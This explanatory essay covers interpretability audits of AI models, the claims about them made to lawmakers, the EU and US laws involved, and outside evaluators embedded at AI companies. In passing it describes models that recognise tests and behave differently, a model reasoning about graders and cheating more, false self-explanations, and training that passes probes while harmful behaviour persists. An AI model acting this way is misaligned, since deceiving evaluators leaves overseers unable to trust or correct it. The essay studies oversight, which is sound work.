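A search that covers a fifth of the possibilities barely changes the original risk estimate of 10%, even if the researchers work carefully. A behavioural test that would expose the mechanism half the time reduces the estimate to 5.3% on its own, and the two together reduce it to about 4.5%. This supports the advice of Barez and colleagues to keep testing behaviour as well. But if the model recognises the test and behaves differently, the test may expose the mechanism much less than half the time. Evidence about evaluation awareness therefore helps researchers judge how much to rely on the behavioural test.

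Nobody knows c for a real model. The sparse autoencoders in both of the longer investigations read one layer, but they may have covered more than one layer's share of the model, because later layers receive most of what earlier ones compute. But an autoencoder can also miss concepts in the layer it reads, as happened in the case of the deleted test file. The verbaliser's output mentioned graders at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no matching feature, and Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned one. With the autoencoder alone, the team would have reported no sign that the model was reasoning about graders.

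Using several methods helps only if they fail in different ways. Anthropic's verbaliser began as an earlier version of the model under study, and Claude models also run many of the audits, grade the results and sort the flagged transcripts. If these models miss the same problems, their results can agree and still be wrong.

Tests of a safety system can also cover only part of it. Three days after publishing its separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that people had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system, although the original wording had suggested that they tested all of it. The correction was ordinary, but outsiders would have had trouble finding the error themselves.

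Outside researchers would have even more trouble repeating the white-box work on a closed model, and trying the same methods on open-weight models would not confirm what Anthropic found in Claude. They also have to rely on Anthropic's choice of examples. For Mythos Preview, even results from a perfect repetition might not fully apply to the final model, since Anthropic did much of the analysis on early versions and says the final model may behave differently.

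Anthropic acknowledges most of these limits. It writes that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests would not show how the model acts in realistic, high-stakes situations. It has recommended that developers routinely include white-box audits in pre-release testing. These audits would be more useful if outsiders could carry them out. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, but at fairly short notice, and the findings they contributed to the card concerned the model's behaviour. Anthropic's promise in autumn 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company could make such outside audits possible if it includes access to the model's activations.

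Outside evaluators could also help estimate d by secretly planting faults in copies of a model, as in the earlier auditing game, and recording how often Anthropic's team finds them. The estimate would probably be somewhat too high, as with any test that uses planted faults, but it would give readers of a system card a rough idea of how much to trust a clean result.

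## What lawmakers were told about interpretability, and what laws ask for

Few legislators can check what they are told about how neural networks work internally. In 2023 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed, in written evidence to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. In April 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay based on the premise that nobody understands these systems and there is little time to change that. Despite this disagreement, neither Amodei nor the firm wanted governments to make developers examine their models' internals. The main American and European legal texts don't require it either.

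### The claim that the problem was solved

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that supporters of AI safety guidelines often brought up the black-box nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It added that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not name the advancements. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want far stricter limits on AI, quote the passage on the website for their book, in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*

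The passage supported a case against restricting open models. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm argued that open models let academics do research without commercial licences, that Britain's economy and security depended on a strong AI industry, and that "overbearing regulations" could hand leadership to China. An obvious objection is that if a developer releases a model nobody understands and it turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies. This objection would be much weaker if researchers already understood the models.

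They did not. The best-known advance of that autumn, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, concerned a model with only 512 neurons.

The firm made the same claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023. The signatories included Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Carmack later said that he had not proofread the statement and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also conceded that the claim was untrue. According to *Lies and deception*, a 2024 post by the journalist Garrison Lovely, Casado kept the claim pinned to his Twitter timeline for months afterward, and neither he nor the firm answered a request for comment.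 Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no attempt to correct the record with either government.

Sharkey and colleagues rejected the claim in their 2025 review, and the rest of the review lists many problems that would already be solved if the claim were true. Several of these researchers build interpretability tools for a living and would have gained from agreeing with the firm.

Andreessen Horowitz had a lot of money at stake. In a 2024 letter against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, the firm mentioned over $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms. After the bill's defeat, Casado discussed his own bias as a venture capitalist in an interview (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*). A financial interest doesn't make a claim false, but it gives a committee reason to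 ask for the name of at least one of the advancements.

It is hard to tell whether the evidence changed anything. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the Lords committee concluded in February 2024 that the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities. The firm would have liked that conclusion, but many other witnesses could have led the committee to it, and the committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk that companies would capture their regulators. A few months later, the House of Commons report *Governance of AI* described the black box as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI poses, and said the reasoning behind a system's recommendations might be "strictly unknowable". That was much closer to the truth, though probably too pessimistic, since researchers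 had already worked out some small circuits.

Interpretability researchers argued about whether their own enthusiasm had contributed to the mistake. Defenders pointed out that Chris Olah's team had always carefully listed what remained to be done. A critic agreed, but thought researchers should still ask how people in government had come to believe the problem was solved or certain to be solved.

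An experiment from late 2024 gives a fair idea of what researchers could do a year after lawmakers heard the evidence. Language models often claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Researchers at the lab Transluce looked for the cause using neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had made for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they asked Llama which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, Llama gave the right answer.

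Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, then noted that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He and Soares guess that interpretability is between a five-thousandth and a fiftieth of the way to where it would need to be. That hundredfold range shows how hard the distance is to estimate, but the demonstration made clear that the problem was not resolved.

### Amodei's essay

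In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls this ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology and argues that it makes most risks from AI harder to deal with. Developers can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive, because a deceptive model would also behave well in tests. They can't find all the ways around a model's safeguards except by trying them. Sceptics have no direct evidence that models seek power, because nobody can catch one "thinking power-hungry, deceitful thoughts".

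The essay's figures give some sense of the gap. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3% or less. Anthropic had also traced only a few circuits and expected there to be millions. The disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders make such counts less meaningful than they seemed at the time, but don't narrow the gap.

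In the essay, Amodei described a company goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately wrote that he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability will be a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, much as doctors use an MRI scan. He worried that this could be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

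In December 2026, the 2027 goal looks ambitious, and the longer prediction is still open. Anthropic has made real progress by moving from examining one finished model to monitoring features throughout training. But its autoencoder missed the reasoning about graders in Claude Mythos Preview, its tools did not explain why cheating had increased, and Nanda said in 2026 that he knew of no lie detector he trusted. It is also unclear how anyone would decide whether Anthropic had met the goal. Judging "most model problems" requires a list of problems, including ones nobody has noticed yet, and judging "reliably" requires an error rate, but Amodei gave neither.

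Nanda disagreed with the broader case soon after the essay appeared. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he argued against treating interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, as he once had. He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable path, but corrected this because Amodei had not quite said so. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth having as one safeguard among several. The difference matters to legislators because a law based on Amodei's hope might one day let a model pass on an interpretability scan alone, which a law based on Nanda's view would never allow.

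Amodei wanted governments to make AI developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from each other and the public could compare them. He opposed making the tests mandatory for the time being, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He also wanted tight controls on exports of AI chips to China. He argued that if democracies were one or two years ahead, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

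All of this also suits Anthropic. The company already published much of what a disclosure law would require, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that must explain their decisions, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. He thanked Tom McGrath of Goodfire for comments on a draft the same month Anthropic invested in Goodfire. Fortune (2026) called a later Amodei essay as much a very long marketing message as a prophecy, but did not suggest that he was insincere, since the steps that make Claude safer also make it more reliable for business customers.

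Andreessen Horowitz stood to gain if legislators believed the problem had gone away. Amodei, by contrast, was admitting a serious defect in his own company's product, which companies rarely do without reason, although he was also offering to sell part of the remedy. His description of how little is understood about AI models is therefore more credible than his estimate of how soon Anthropic will change that.

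### What the legal texts require

| Text | Force | Position on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| America's AI Action Plan (2025) | Government policy | Recommends funding research |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Permitted; users must be able to interpret outputs |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Permitted as a way to evaluate models |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary | Permitted as a way to evaluate models |
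| GDPR | Binding | Absent; people can ask about the logic of a decision |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding | Absent; developers must disclose their safety practices |

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the most favourable of these to the field. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends that the defence research agency DARPA lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, and that the national research strategy prioritise these subjects. The plan itself provides no money for this and puts no duty on developers. Its main drafter was Dean Ball, who warmly praised Cammarata's essay in October 2026.

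The EU's AI Act uses the word "interpret" in a different sense from mechanistic interpretability. It requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. An employer would need to know what a score of 0.8 means, how often such scores are wrong, and for which applicants the system works badly. Ordinary testing can provide this information. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Giving that explanation doesn't require tracing a circuit either.

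The Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to interpretability, because they require developers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If interpretability tools became good enough to count as state of the art, this duty could cover them without any change to the law. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The phrase seems broad enough to include parameters and activations, which are not source code, but a developer with trade secrets to protect might dispute that.

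The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks. Companies that sign the code generally also have to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer could add a study of the model's internals to its evaluations, but the code doesn't require one.

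Lawyers have argued for years about whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains a right to an explanation. Its binding articles give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The phrase "right to an explanation" comes from readings of a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

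A company can often answer that last question without looking inside the model, by changing the applicant's income, running the system again and seeing whether the decision changes. If the system is a language model, the company might instead ask it for its reasons and pass them on, though they could be false. Claude described the schoolbook method of addition while computing the sum in another way, and a model could give a rejected borrower an equally fluent but false explanation. Amodei cites mortgages as a market where AI can't legally be used because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Interpretability could help there by checking whether the stated reasons match the computation, though a simpler scoring model would often be cheaper.

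California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, came close to what Amodei had asked for. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Anthropic supported the bill. But the law doesn't single out interpretability, so a developer that never examines its model's internals can comply without having to point that out.

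Requiring an audit would not settle this either, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own published rules by reading documents and talking to staff. The auditor needs access to the model's activations only if those rules depend on them, or if the law specifies what auditors may see.

### What a regulator could do with reliable tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe several uses for interpretability in regulation. A regulator could check a developer's evaluations by examining whether the model recognised that it was being tested, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After an incident, investigators could examine whether the model had represented its action as forbidden or had made an honest mistake, which might affect the remedy and who is liable. A regulator could also verify compliance. For example, if a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge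 of how to make a pathogen, studying the model's internals might show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only learned not to mention it.

Investigators currently work mostly without such tools. The evaluation organisation METR proposes to investigate incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These methods can explain a lot, especially when a model has written down its reasoning.

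Policy researchers at ARI, an advocacy group in Washington, divide interpretability methods into two kinds. They call mechanistic interpretability precise but impractical, and representation interpretability (roughly, probes and steering) practical but imprecise. They want governments to encourage both and to treat the results as useful but incomplete evidence. That seems about right for research policy, but a regulator who wants to fine a company or block a release needs stronger evidence.

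Interpretability lacks an agreed standard. Two laboratories can train different autoencoders on the same model and get different features, so a finding such as "no deception feature was active" depends on which autoencoder was used. A standard would have to specify which parts of the model to examine, which method to use, and what result counts as a failure.

Error rates are also missing. Planted faults could supply them, as they could for Anthropic's own audits, but a regulator would need a lot of them. If an auditing team detects each fault with probability d, the chance that it finds n independent faults in a row is:

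chance of a perfect record = dⁿ

For a regulator to be 95% confident that a method catches at least a given share of faults, the test must include enough planted faults that a worse method would catch all of them less than 5% of the time.

| Detection rate to be shown | Planted faults the team must find without a miss |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

Published auditing games have involved far fewer faults than the lower rows require. The faults must also differ, since finding the same fault 59 times proves little. The regulator would need a second set of tests on models without faults to measure false alarms, because a company that misses a release date because of a false alarm will probably sue.

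A law that required a model to score below a certain level on a known probe before release would also give the developer a strong reason to train the model until it did. The experiments with frozen probes showed that such training can leave the harmful behaviour in place. A regulator could keep its probes secret or fit new ones for every model, but then the developer couldn't know in advance whether the model would pass, and lawmakers usually try to avoid that kind of uncertainty.

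None of this is possible without access. Goyal and colleagues found that the access auditors need varies with the task, so a law could sensibly base the access it gives them on the question they have to answer.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide points out that this oversight is voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish.

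Anthropic went further than OpenAI. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story syndicated by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons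 chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is still developing a middle level of access that would allow publication without approval.

Accounts differ on whether METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's models. NDTV's version lists model architecture among the things that are off limits to METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also from Reuters, Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from METR's reports, which implies that METR may see them. If NDTV's version is right, METR could still train probes, but it could not trace circuits, because that requires knowing how the parts of the model connect.

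OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower, and each covers a different subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes most of the terms.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
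| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, so Apollo and METR might also be able to study internals, depending on which tools OpenAI lets them run. But only Goodfire's agreement makes studying internals the purpose of the work, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI. As things stand, the public will learn most from the evaluators whose work depends least on model internals. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

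The engagements are also short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, with a second assessment planned for early 2027. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was much of the reason for embedding outsiders.

Payment raises the same doubts about independence as it did with Goodfire. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, working through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since late 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should be its embedded evaluator. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that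 would fund their own work, which would remove the conflict of interest but limit the work to what philanthropy can fund.

An evaluator who works by invitation must also negotiate for access. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer. A law could spare auditors that negotiation by listing what they are entitled to examine. For interpretability, the list would have to name activations and parameters.
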